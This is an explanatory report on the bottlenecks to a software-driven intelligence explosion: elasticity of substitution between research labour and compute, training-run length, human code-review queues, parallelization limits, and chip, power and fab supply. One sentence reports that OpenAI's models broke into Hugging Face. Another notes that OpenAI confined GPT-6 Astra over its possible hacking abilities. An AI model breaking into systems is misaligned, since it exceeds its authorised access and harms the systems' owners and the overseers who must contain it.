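Agents can test a new optimiser only by training models with it, so a thousand agents with one idea each would need a thousand sets of test runs. On a fixed number of chips, most of those runs would have to wait.

Careful planning can shorten the wait for experiments, but sceptics of a software-driven intelligence explosion doubt that it can do so for long. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out their case before arguing against it. The sceptics argue that as the easy ideas run out, each further gain takes more experiments than the last. Once agents have made the experiments as efficient as they can, progress on a fixed number of chips slows, however many agents a company runs.

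### Ten times the labour on the same chips

How soon that happens depends on how well extra labour can make up for missing compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company increases its compute per employee when staff become 1% more expensive relative to compute. Labour and compute are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If they are complements, a fixed amount of compute limits the pace of research, however much labour is added.

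At exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but extra labour helps less and less. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from an AI safety research group, offers this guess for AI research:

speed of progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Ten times the labour on the same chips makes progress about 3.5 times as fast. Redwood Research also finds exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible, which would put the speedup between 2 and 5 times. Ten times the labour here means the same staff working ten times as fast, which would help more than hiring ten times as many people. The formula covers only algorithms, which Redwood Research credits with about two-thirds of AI progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs. To double the overall pace, staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast.

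If the elasticity is 0.5 and the two inputs have equal weight, the formula becomes

speed of progress = 1 / (0.5/labour + 0.5/compute)

If each result takes half a day of work followed by half a day of running experiments on chips, doing the work ten times as fast cuts the total to 0.55 of a day, making progress 1.8 times as fast. Even if the work were instant, the half-day on the chips would remain, so progress could be at most twice as fast.

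| Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (labour exponent 0.55) | 3.5 | 13 | 45 | none |
| 0.83 (equal weights) | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 (equal weights) | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 (equal weights) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Sceptics have applied to AI research an estimate from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. If that figure held for AI research, even an unlimited supply of brilliant agents could not make software progress six times as fast as today without more computing power.

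Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what the elasticity means for a loop in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips:

- If it is above 1, progress accelerates when *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1.
- If it is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's exponent has to be above 1. With Chan and colleagues' *r* of 1.39 and an exponent of 0.55, the product is only 0.76, so progress fades.
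- If it is below 1, progress eventually fades whatever the value of *r*, unless ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

### Opposite estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu then estimated the elasticity from what companies had bought. Their 27 observations each cover one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, the price of compute fell steeply relative to wages. The more companies responded by raising compute per employee, the higher the elasticity.

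Their first version counts research compute directly and gives an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58. On this estimate, labour can easily replace compute, so a shortage of chips would not stop the loop.

The second version counts near-frontier experiments:

number of experiments = *x* × research compute / training compute

Here *x* describes how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If a test a thousandth the size of the largest training run is informative enough, *x* is 1,000. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

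The estimates differ because the largest training runs grew so quickly. Computation became cheaper, but an experiment using a fixed fraction of the largest run's compute became more expensive, and its price rose faster than wages. Companies still shifted their spending from staff to compute. This looks like a switch to a cheaper substitute for staff if companies were buying computation, whereas if they were buying near-frontier experiments, they were spending more on something that had become more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without it.

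The dispute is therefore about whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Researchers may learn little from tests on small models about what works at ever larger scales, but they can already extrapolate some results from very small runs.

Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu could not observe how much compute the companies used for research. They took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the second version estimates the effect of an input that never changes in the data. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

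The first estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. A different method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make labour and compute weak complements. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 would still allow progress to become around 300 times as fast before it reached the ceiling. How far the elasticity falls below 1 therefore matters more for the next few years than whether it falls below 1 at all.

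### Gains that appear only at large scale

A fixed supply of chips would also limit the size of the final training run, and some algorithms help much more in large runs than in small ones. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which algorithms were responsible.

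Researchers took a small modern Transformer, replaced its components with older versions one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer from an older type of network called the LSTM, together cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so the gains from individual improvements can overlap. Including published estimates for changes they had not tested, the total gain at small scale was still less than a factor of 100.

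Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. They extrapolated that at 2023 levels of compute, switching to an early Transformer gave a 352-fold gain. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, multiplied that gain by another 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of their reconstructed 3,360-fold total, measured on a logarithmic scale.

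This supports the suspicion that some of the measured software progress came from larger computers. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that use only part of their network for each piece of text. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two, which means no progress. Estimates of *r* that rely on an old baseline could therefore be much too high for a loop with fixed chips.

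The largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the factor of 352 comes from extending their trend to much larger training runs. A better-tuned LSTM might also have narrowed the gap. When the team made the difference between the two trends a quarter larger or smaller, the same two changes still accounted for most of the gain the team could explain. The study stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major part of training, so it provides little evidence on whether more recent gains depend on scale in the same way.

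### Getting more from each chip

Forethought expects compute to be less of a bottleneck in AI research than in manufacturing, with an elasticity of substitution most likely between 0.83 and 1. Estimates from the wider economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, but they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by only about a factor of two. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter. Most cover only a year or so, before firms have reorganised to use the extra labour well, whereas fast AI agents might reorganise research in days or weeks.

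Forethought also cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. Without more chips, a sixfold speedup would be impossible if the elasticity were below about 0.72 and the weights were equal. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and Forethought's own range is based on judgment and conversations with researchers.

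More concretely, agents might learn to extrapolate from smaller runs, which would raise *x* in Whitfill and Wu's formula. If a test half the size became equally informative, the same chips could run twice as many useful tests. But small runs can mislead. The scaling rule that Chinchilla replaced came from experiments on small models, and companies that followed it would have wasted compute on large ones. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small model sizes, but also to mistakes such as leaving some parameters out of the count. More careful agents could avoid such mistakes without using more chips.

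Forethought adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken this argument, because the growth of training runs may have produced much of the measured progress and hidden a slowdown in the discovery of new ideas.

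*Better software also lets the same chips run more experiments.* When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many test models of a given capability. If AI systems do all the labour, the efficiency gain doubles that too. Both inputs to research have then doubled, so research goes twice as fast whatever the elasticity, and the condition for acceleration is that *r* is above 1. But this works only if the test models can stay at the same level of capability. Better software also improves the frontier model, and if the test models have to keep up with it, the number of useful tests does not rise.

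Better choices can also save compute. In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 needed a little under half as much experiment compute as the best expert attempt. If a whole company could get 2.3 times as much out of its experiments, then with ten times the labour and an elasticity of 0.5, progress would be 3.7 times as fast instead of 1.8. The ceiling on the speedup from adding labour would rise from 2 to 4.6, and it would keep rising only if the agents' judgment kept improving.

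Finally, *some ideas hardly need an experiment*. An agent can time a new kernel in minutes, find a bug by reading the training code, or improve the tools around a finished model without retraining it. Forethought argues that a company needs only one route to better AI that isn't limited by compute. Working through a neural network's arithmetic by thought alone, though possible in principle, would take far more compute than the experiment it replaced, because agents run on chips too. Faster kernels, bug fixes and better tools are more promising, though the possible gains from faster kernels are small.

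Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute (chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software) at least 100,000-fold in under a year. It expects a lack of compute to limit progress only in the late stages, after research labour has grown by a factor of about 100,000. Its own formula suggests that the limit would slow progress earlier. If labour and compute have equal weights, and labour grows a thousandfold while compute stays fixed, progress would be about 32 times as fast with an elasticity of substitution of 1, but only 10 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.83. Even a tenfold speed-up would be enormous for anyone trying to regulate AI.

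### How companies divide their chips

A company's spending on experiments is some evidence of how much it needs them. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI's 2024 figures with those of two smaller Chinese companies, which disclosed their spending before going public.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
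|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, generated data, basic research and models that the companies never released. The figures measure spending, and experiments often leave chips idle between runs, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the actual computation than of the spending. MiniMax's share is also uncertain because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model whose size it did not disclose.

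Companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, since they can copy what has worked for others. MiniMax's higher share fits this, but Z.ai's does not. Epoch AI doubts that borrowed ideas can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. A follower still has to work out which ideas matter and then train its own model, which takes perhaps three months, and the leaders keep improving in the meantime.

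Serving customers also takes chips away from research. Anthropic's projections in December 2025 implied total expenses of about $9.7 billion for that year. Epoch AI, using figures from the news site The Information, estimates that training Anthropic's models cost $4.1 billion. The rest covered the chips that serve users, staff, and all other expenses.

Agents now compete with experiments for research chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents internally had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. OpenAI evidently thinks the extra labour is worth some lost experiments, but it has not published the share itself. If agents did all the work, Redwood Research's exponents would imply giving 55% of research chips to agents and 45% to experiments.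 With a fixed number of chips, a company that kept adding AI labour would eventually have to cut into its experiments, unless each agent needed less compute.

The same trade-off applies when a company loses compute. If export controls cut a company off from three-quarters of its chips while its research labour stayed the same, progress would fall to 54% of its former speed under Redwood Research's formula, or to 40% with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights.

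The gap between the company's major releases would then grow to about 1.9 or 2.5 times its former length. Outsiders could not work out the elasticity from such a delay unless they knew how much compute the company had lost. Final training runs would also take longer on fewer chips, so part of the delay might come from those runs rather than from experiments.

### Data that could settle the dispute

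A company could test this most cleanly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive, but suggest lowering the cost by using AI agents in place of people, because a company can easily give one team ten times as many agents as another.

An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help show which input matters more, but they would be a poor guide to the elasticity. With equal weights, doubling the researchers makes progress 1.41 times as fast if the elasticity is 1 and 1.33 times as fast if it is 0.5, and no manager can guess that precisely. Asking about a hundred times the researchers would distinguish the two cases much better, since progress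 would be 10 times as fast in the first and 2 times as fast in the second, but managers have no experience of anything like that.

Companies could also publish how much compute they spend on experiments each year, which would replace Whitfill and Wu's weakest assumption with data. To test whether experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, a company could search its records for the smallest experiment that correctly predicted the gain from each change it adopted in a frontier model. If those experiments have stayed the same size while the final runs grew, a shortage of chips would be much less likely to stop the loop.

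## How short can the interval between model generations become?

How quickly one generation of models can follow another depends on the steps that have to happen in order. A company with unlimited chips could run a thousand experiments side by side, but it would still have to train a new model before testing it.

### The steps in order

Developers first have to settle the training recipe through experiments and code, then use it for pretraining, the main training run. Post-training requires the pretrained model, the final tests require the post-trained model, and release comes after the tests. OpenAI notes that a failure at any point can hold up the entire process.

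The main training run is the only stage whose length is well documented. It can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, and Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

A training run takes so long partly because its steps must happen in order. The training process adjusts the model's weights a little, measures the remaining errors and adjusts the weights again. If a run needs a million adjustments and each takes five seconds, it lasts about 58 days. More chips can speed up each adjustment or let it use more text, but they can't calculate adjustment 500 before adjustment 499 is done.

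Companies publish much less about the other steps. Release can come in stages. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models* reported that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to partners that the US government had approved. Safety problems can also add time. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.

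### Releases, generations and gains

New models come out far more often than these steps would suggest. According to *The Model Avalanche*, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *AI Releases Are Accelerating...Even More?* dates Opus 4.7 to April and Opus 4.8 to May. The first three gaps between releases were three months each, and the next two were two months and one month.

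*OpenAI vs. Anthropic vs. Google* dates OpenAI's release of GPT-5 to 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.1 to that November. GPT-5.5 followed in April 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September, so OpenAI took thirteen months to go from GPT-5 to GPT-6, with several versions in between. Google took eleven months to go from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which *Four Frontier AI Models Shipped in Eight Days* dates to February 2026.

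In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted 24 flagship releases by seven companies in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. That is an average of one release per company every three and a half months in 2025 and about every two months in 2026.

A three-month training run can't fit between releases a month apart, so these releases must either share a pretrained model or come from overlapping projects. Outsiders usually can't tell which, because companies rarely disclose how they built a model. Release dates therefore show how often a company releases models, which may be much more often than it completes the whole sequence of steps.

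More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that pace, a company at the frontier could release a model every six months that gains 7 points, or one every month that gains a little over 1. OpenAI's o1 scored 6 points more than o1-mini, released three months earlier, and o3 scored about 4 points more than o1 after another four months. Epoch AI also analyses the data with scores that rise smoothly between record-setting models, so that more frequent releases don't look like acceleration.

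Monthly releases with small gains mean more reviews for overseers, but each model gives them some warning about the next. Ord points out that if each release brings a larger gain instead, society loses the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

### Amdahl's law

Steps that don't speed up limit the whole cycle, just as experiments on a fixed number of chips limit research. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. As an illustration, take a six-month cycle with three months of experiments and coding, followed by three months of training and testing. If agents do the first half *s* times as fast,

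length of cycle in months = 3/*s* + 3

With *s* = 10, the cycle takes 3.3 months, so models arrive 1.8 times as often. With *s* = 100, it takes 3.03 months. Speeding up the first half alone cannot bring the cycle below three months. Once the first half is ten times faster, halving the second half would cut the cycle to 1.8 months, saving far more time than any further speed-up of the first half could.

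Forecasters disagree about how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of progress. In a 2026 note, METR guesses about 3.5 times. Redwood Research guesses around 5 times, and puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, at around 8. Anthropic estimated about 40 times, roughly ten times the speed-up it had observed.

Under Amdahl's law, these figures would mean that researchers' own work takes 70%, 63%, 57% or 51% of the cycle. The forecasters did not derive their guesses this way, and they define the overall pace somewhat differently. But the calculation helps explain why the guesses can differ so much. When almost half of a cycle can't speed up, a difference of a few percentage points in that share greatly changes how fast the rest has to go.

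### The queue for human review

Anthropic's engineers now merge about eight times as much code per day as they did in 2024, and the company says human code review has become a new bottleneck.

A queue forms even when agents submit changes only slightly faster than reviewers can read them. If reviewers can read 100 changes a day and agents submit 110, the backlog grows by ten a day, and after a month each new change waits three days. Anthropic has not said how long its changes wait, so nobody outside the company can tell how much waiting for review slows its research.

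Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its codebase. Looking back, the company found that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is impressive, since experts wrote and approved the code, but the review would still have missed about two-thirds of the bugs.

Agents also wait for people partway through tasks. At OpenAI, in roughly the first half of 2026, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

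A training run takes time whatever a company decides, while a review queue can be shortened immediately by reviewing less. As the rest of the cycle gets shorter, cutting review saves a larger share of the total time. But reviewers are often the first people who could notice that something has gone wrong.

### Ways around the training run

If the main training run sets the minimum interval between model generations, a company can try to avoid that run, shorten it, or start the next one before it finishes.

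Developers can improve the same model repeatedly without another pretraining run. Post-training can add new skills, and better tools or instructions can improve an agent without changing its weights. Chan and colleagues list this as a possible way around long training runs, but say it is unclear how far it can go. Ord doubts that the fastest loops would produce large gains by themselves. An agent that keeps rewriting the software around it might complete a round in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes a model good at research, so the gains would probably run out quickly if the model stayed the same.

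A company can use a gain in training efficiency either to train a better model in the same time or to train an equally good one faster. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) calculates how much the second choice slows the acceleration of progress. Suppose software has to double in quality five times before software research goes twice as fast. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, the training run also has to take half as long, which uses up one more doubling. The pace then doubles after every six doublings in software quality instead of five, so progress still accelerates, but more slowly.

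The extra doubling of software that retraining requires matters more when progress would otherwise accelerate quickly. Under Chan and colleagues' estimates of how research responds to effort, the pace of progress doubles after about 2.6 doublings of software, or about 3.6 with retraining. In an extreme case where one doubling would otherwise be enough, retraining raises the requirement to two.

This reasoning assumes that runs get shorter gradually as AI takes over research. Forethought also modelled a sudden switch to full automation, with software improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how many months pass before software quality becomes infinite in the model, a figure meant only for comparing speeds.

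| Doublings of software before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In Forethought's model, retraining makes the intelligence explosion take two to three and a half times as long. Some of that delay is because the versions with retraining give only half of the compute to research. The model also treats retraining as continuous, so it leaves out the minimum interval that separate, consecutive runs would impose. Forethought calls the work a rough research note, and its assumption that frontier models appear one to two years apart is already out of date.

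So far, the trend has been towards longer runs, but that may soon stop. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects frontier systems to reach that length around 2027. A longer run has to start earlier, with older chips and methods. In a simple model, a run that takes *L* years and has to finish by a fixed date delivers useful training in proportion to

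*L* × *e*^(−*gL*)

where *g* is the rate at which methods improve. This is highest when *L* = 1/*g*. If methods become three times as efficient every year, *g* is 1.1 and the best length is about eleven months. If they improve ten times as fast, it is just over one month. Faster research would therefore give companies a reason to choose shorter runs, even if nothing forced them to.

A company could release models more often by overlapping their development. In the illustrative cycle, it could start and release a model every month, although each would still take six months to make and six would be in progress at once. Three of the six would be in training or testing at any time, which takes a lot of compute. But final training runs are a small part of R&D compute at a company like OpenAI, so it could probably run several at once.

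Overlap shortens the time between releases more than it shortens the loop. A newly finished model can help with every project still under way, but it can't change a recipe that another model has already used. Even if the next training run starts the day the new model is ready, the first model to benefit fully from its ideas arrives three months later.

A company can use a model for research before releasing it. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff about their productivity with Claude Mythos Preview, which outside users received only in April. Testing for public release and the release itself then don't delay the company's research, although they still affect when everyone else gets the model. By the time a regulator can examine a new generation, the company may have been using it for weeks to help build the next one.

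Internal safeguards can add back some delay between model generations. In August 2026, OpenAI confined GPT-6 Astra to more secure research environments after preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. The chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week. Most of that capacity went to other models, so the restriction slowed work on Astra more than research as a whole.

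### What a minimum interval does to an explosion

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses "generation time" to mean how long one pass around the feedback loop takes. It could be decades for designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines, but it is months for improving pretraining and seconds for improving the software around an agent.

A 1985 model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff shows why the generation time matters so much. If AI systems did all the work of making computers faster, each doubling in speed would halve the time needed for the next. If the first doubling took two years, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

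If no doubling can take less than three months, computers at the end of year four are 32 times as fast as at the start, instead of infinitely fast. Their speed then multiplies by 16 every year. That growth is still far faster than anything the computer industry has achieved.

Ord proves more generally that progress can't become infinite by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. No gain per generation, however large, can make up for a generation time that stops shrinking. But even small gains are enough if the generations keep getting shorter and the gains add up without limit.

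Once the time between generations reaches a minimum, the shape of progress depends on the gain per generation. Progress is linear if each generation adds the same amount and exponential if each adds the same percentage, which Ord finds quite plausible. In that case, progress during an explosion would accelerate while AI shortened the loop, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once the loop could get no shorter, and level off as the systems approached some limit.

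Progress could accelerate without a shorter interval between generations if each one brought a larger percentage improvement than the last. Suppose a new model arrives every three months, and the first improves research ability by a factor of 2, the next by 4 and the one after by 16. The doubling time for research ability falls from three months to one and a half, and then to about three weeks. A safety team would still have three months between models, but would have to assess a much larger change in each.

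For this reason, Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and for reinforcement learning. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for self-improving AI, lists the time per generation as an open research question. Ord said in a July 2026 interview with Wiblin that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. But he also warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

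### Work that agents can't do side by side

The work before the training run also limits how short the cycle can be, because some research has to happen in order. The standard growth equation ignores this limit, but the economist Trammell (2026) adds it in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. In this model, useful research effort at any moment equals the number of researchers or the number that current tools can keep productively busy, whichever is smaller. Better tools for dividing and combining work raise the second number, such as Anthropic's agent teams, which let more agents work on one project.

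What happens next depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the standard model still holds.
- If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself advances, progress still accelerates, but less quickly.
- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation can make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

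Trammell sees two sources of the ceiling in AI research. Some calculations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments at once but can't make each one finish sooner. Agents also have to avoid duplicating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. That should be easier for AI systems than for people, because a new copy can start with everything another copy knows. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-off jump in how many researchers can work together, after which any further rise in the ceiling would have to come from more research.

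Copies of the same model also tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Prime Intellect's optimiser contest offers some support, since almost every model found the same winning ideas. But researchers have barely studied how many agents can usefully work on a problem, or how fast that limit rises. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping and whether better coordination tools change that point.

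Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, expects the losses from coordination to be large. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he grants that models are now central to their own development, but argues that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. He writes that a researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, but few people can make good use of thirty or forty, and hardly anyone could think of three hundred useful tasks a day.

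Complexity also slows progress. Agents are good at raising one score, but the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance without damaging the model's other skills. This fits the PostTrainBench results, where agents got most of the way to the official models' performance by improving one skill at a time.

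Lambert argues from experience and does not measure any of these losses. The limit on how many agents one person can direct matters less once agents direct other agents, as they already do at Anthropic, though he expects the directing agents to run into the same problem. The rapid fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026 also does not look linear, even if extra compute explains part of it.

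Agents may not remove the delays caused by competition for chips inside a company. Lambert expects people to keep deciding which projects get chips. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes those decisions as a mixture of bureaucracy and internal politics that looks much harder to automate than coding. A two-week argument over chips takes up a twelfth of a six-month cycle, but if the rest of the cycle shrank to two weeks, the argument would take up half.

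## How do chips, electricity and physical work limit the loop?

Companies argue over chips partly because they can't buy as many as they want, though supply is growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew roughly sixfold.

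Those figures count only new chips. The world's total stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, but that average includes the surge of 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will eventually slow to that rate. It was already down to 2.6-fold over a recent year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* series. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year, largely because newer chips are better at running them. The supply of AI research labour can therefore grow faster than the supply of chips for experiments.

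A single company's computing power can grow faster than the world's supply for a while. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If its computing power grew fourfold a year while the world's supply grew 2.5-fold, its share of the supply would rise by 60% a year. If it started with a tenth of the supply, it would need every AI chip in the world within about five years.

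### One data centre in chips

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest known AI data centre. Epoch AI estimates its IT power, the power its computing hardware can draw, at 1,246 megawatts (MW), enough for a mid-sized city. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have a total of 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power. With cooling and other overheads, they need 20.4 GW, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

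Colossus 2 is a convenient site for converting power into chips, because its owner has disclosed what it bought. A company filing, quoted in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), lists batches of 110,000, 110,000 and at least 220,000 Nvidia processors. That makes about 440,000 chips, at a time when the site had an estimated 946 MW of IT power:

946,000 kW / 440,000 chips ≈ 2.15 kW per chip

The chip itself uses a little over half of this. The rest goes to the ordinary processors, memory and networking around it, for which Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies the chip's own power by about 1.74. At 2.15 kW each, the site's latest figure implies

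1,246,000 kW / 2.15 kW ≈ 580,000 chips

Together these chips match about 1.5 million of Nvidia's older H100s. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the actual number of chips could easily be 450,000 or 750,000.

### What takes longest to build

Data centres can be built quickly. At Colossus 2, workers began clearing land beside an existing building in February 2025, and the first 110,000 chips were running by October. The site reached 946 MW in June 2026, sixteen months after work began.

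Electricity could have held this up for much longer. SpaceXAI installed its own gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Companies often generate power on site so that they can open before the grid connection is ready, though Epoch AI finds that almost every data centre connects to the grid in the end. But the developers of the largest proposed sites intend to build and run their own off-grid power, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). Developers who avoid the wait for a grid connection still have to wait for turbines.

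Chip factories, known as fabs, take longest. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most advanced AI chips. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one or two to ramp up production, with "no shortcuts" (Culpium, *TSMC to Musk*, 2026). A company that decided to build a fab today would therefore wait three to five years for its full output. In June, Wei said that customers already wanted more than TSMC could supply (Wang, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, 2026).

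TSMC can add some capacity sooner than Wei's rule implies. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reports that the company expects a fab announced in October 2026 to start production in the first half of 2028. The shorter timeline may be because TSMC already has fabs in the city. The company is also converting some older production lines to the 3-nanometre process, which doesn't require a new building.

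AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips, and advanced packaging to join the stacks to the processor. Epoch AI found that memory and packaging, not the processors themselves, limited AI chip production in 2025. Another processor fab would do little for AI companies unless memory and packaging capacity also grew.

Decisions companies have already made largely determine how much hardware will exist in 2028. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW that year, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That is less than twice the power of Colossus 2 today. Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, it would grow about sixfold by mid-2028. For that pace to continue,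 either Fairwater's chips would have to do more than three times as much computing per watt, or a site that nobody has started building would have to overtake it.

### Paying for the hardware

In Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. Doubling the capacity of the 99 tracked sites would cost about $600 billion. If the servers last five years, a one-gigawatt site has to earn more than $5 billion a year to replace them, before its owner pays for electricity, staff or interest.

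The biggest cloud companies have paid for most of this from their own income, but that is ending. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected on its *AI data centers* page that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, further growth in spending depends on savings, lenders and investors.

Better models can bring in revenue that pays for more chips, but chipmakers have to commit money to new capacity long before that revenue arrives. TSMC expected to spend $52–56 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2026, up from about $41 billion in 2025, according to SemiWiki. If demand for AI falls before a new factory opens, TSMC is left with an expensive idle factory, so it has reason to expand more cautiously than its customers would like.

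The world's supply of chips also takes years to grow, even when buyers have more money to spend. A company whose agents suddenly became ten times as useful could outbid others for existing chips, or rent capacity from a rival, as Anthropic has done at Colossus 2 since June 2026. Either would help that company at once, but wouldn't immediately increase the world's total.

### Three feedback loops

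AI systems could shorten some of these delays by improving the hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three loops by what the AI systems improve. In the software loop, they improve algorithms, data and code. In the chip technology loop, they design better chips and better ways of making them. In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots build more chip factories and do all the work this requires, including mining the raw materials.

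| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model, less for post-training | 50% | 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Months to bring a new method into the factories, then many months to make the chips | 65% | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Years to build new fabs | 80% | 10⁵ times, using energy captured on Earth |

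Forethought thinks the slowest loop is also the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, even without new ideas, and better robots would raise output further. Software research depends on new ideas, which get harder to find. Chip research does too, but its returns have been unusually good. Forethought estimates that each doubling of research inputs has produced about five doublings in computing power per dollar, while Eth and Davidson cite seven.

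Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% if the software and chip technology loops run together, and at 90% if all three loops do. These percentages are rough judgments and don't account for regulation or war.

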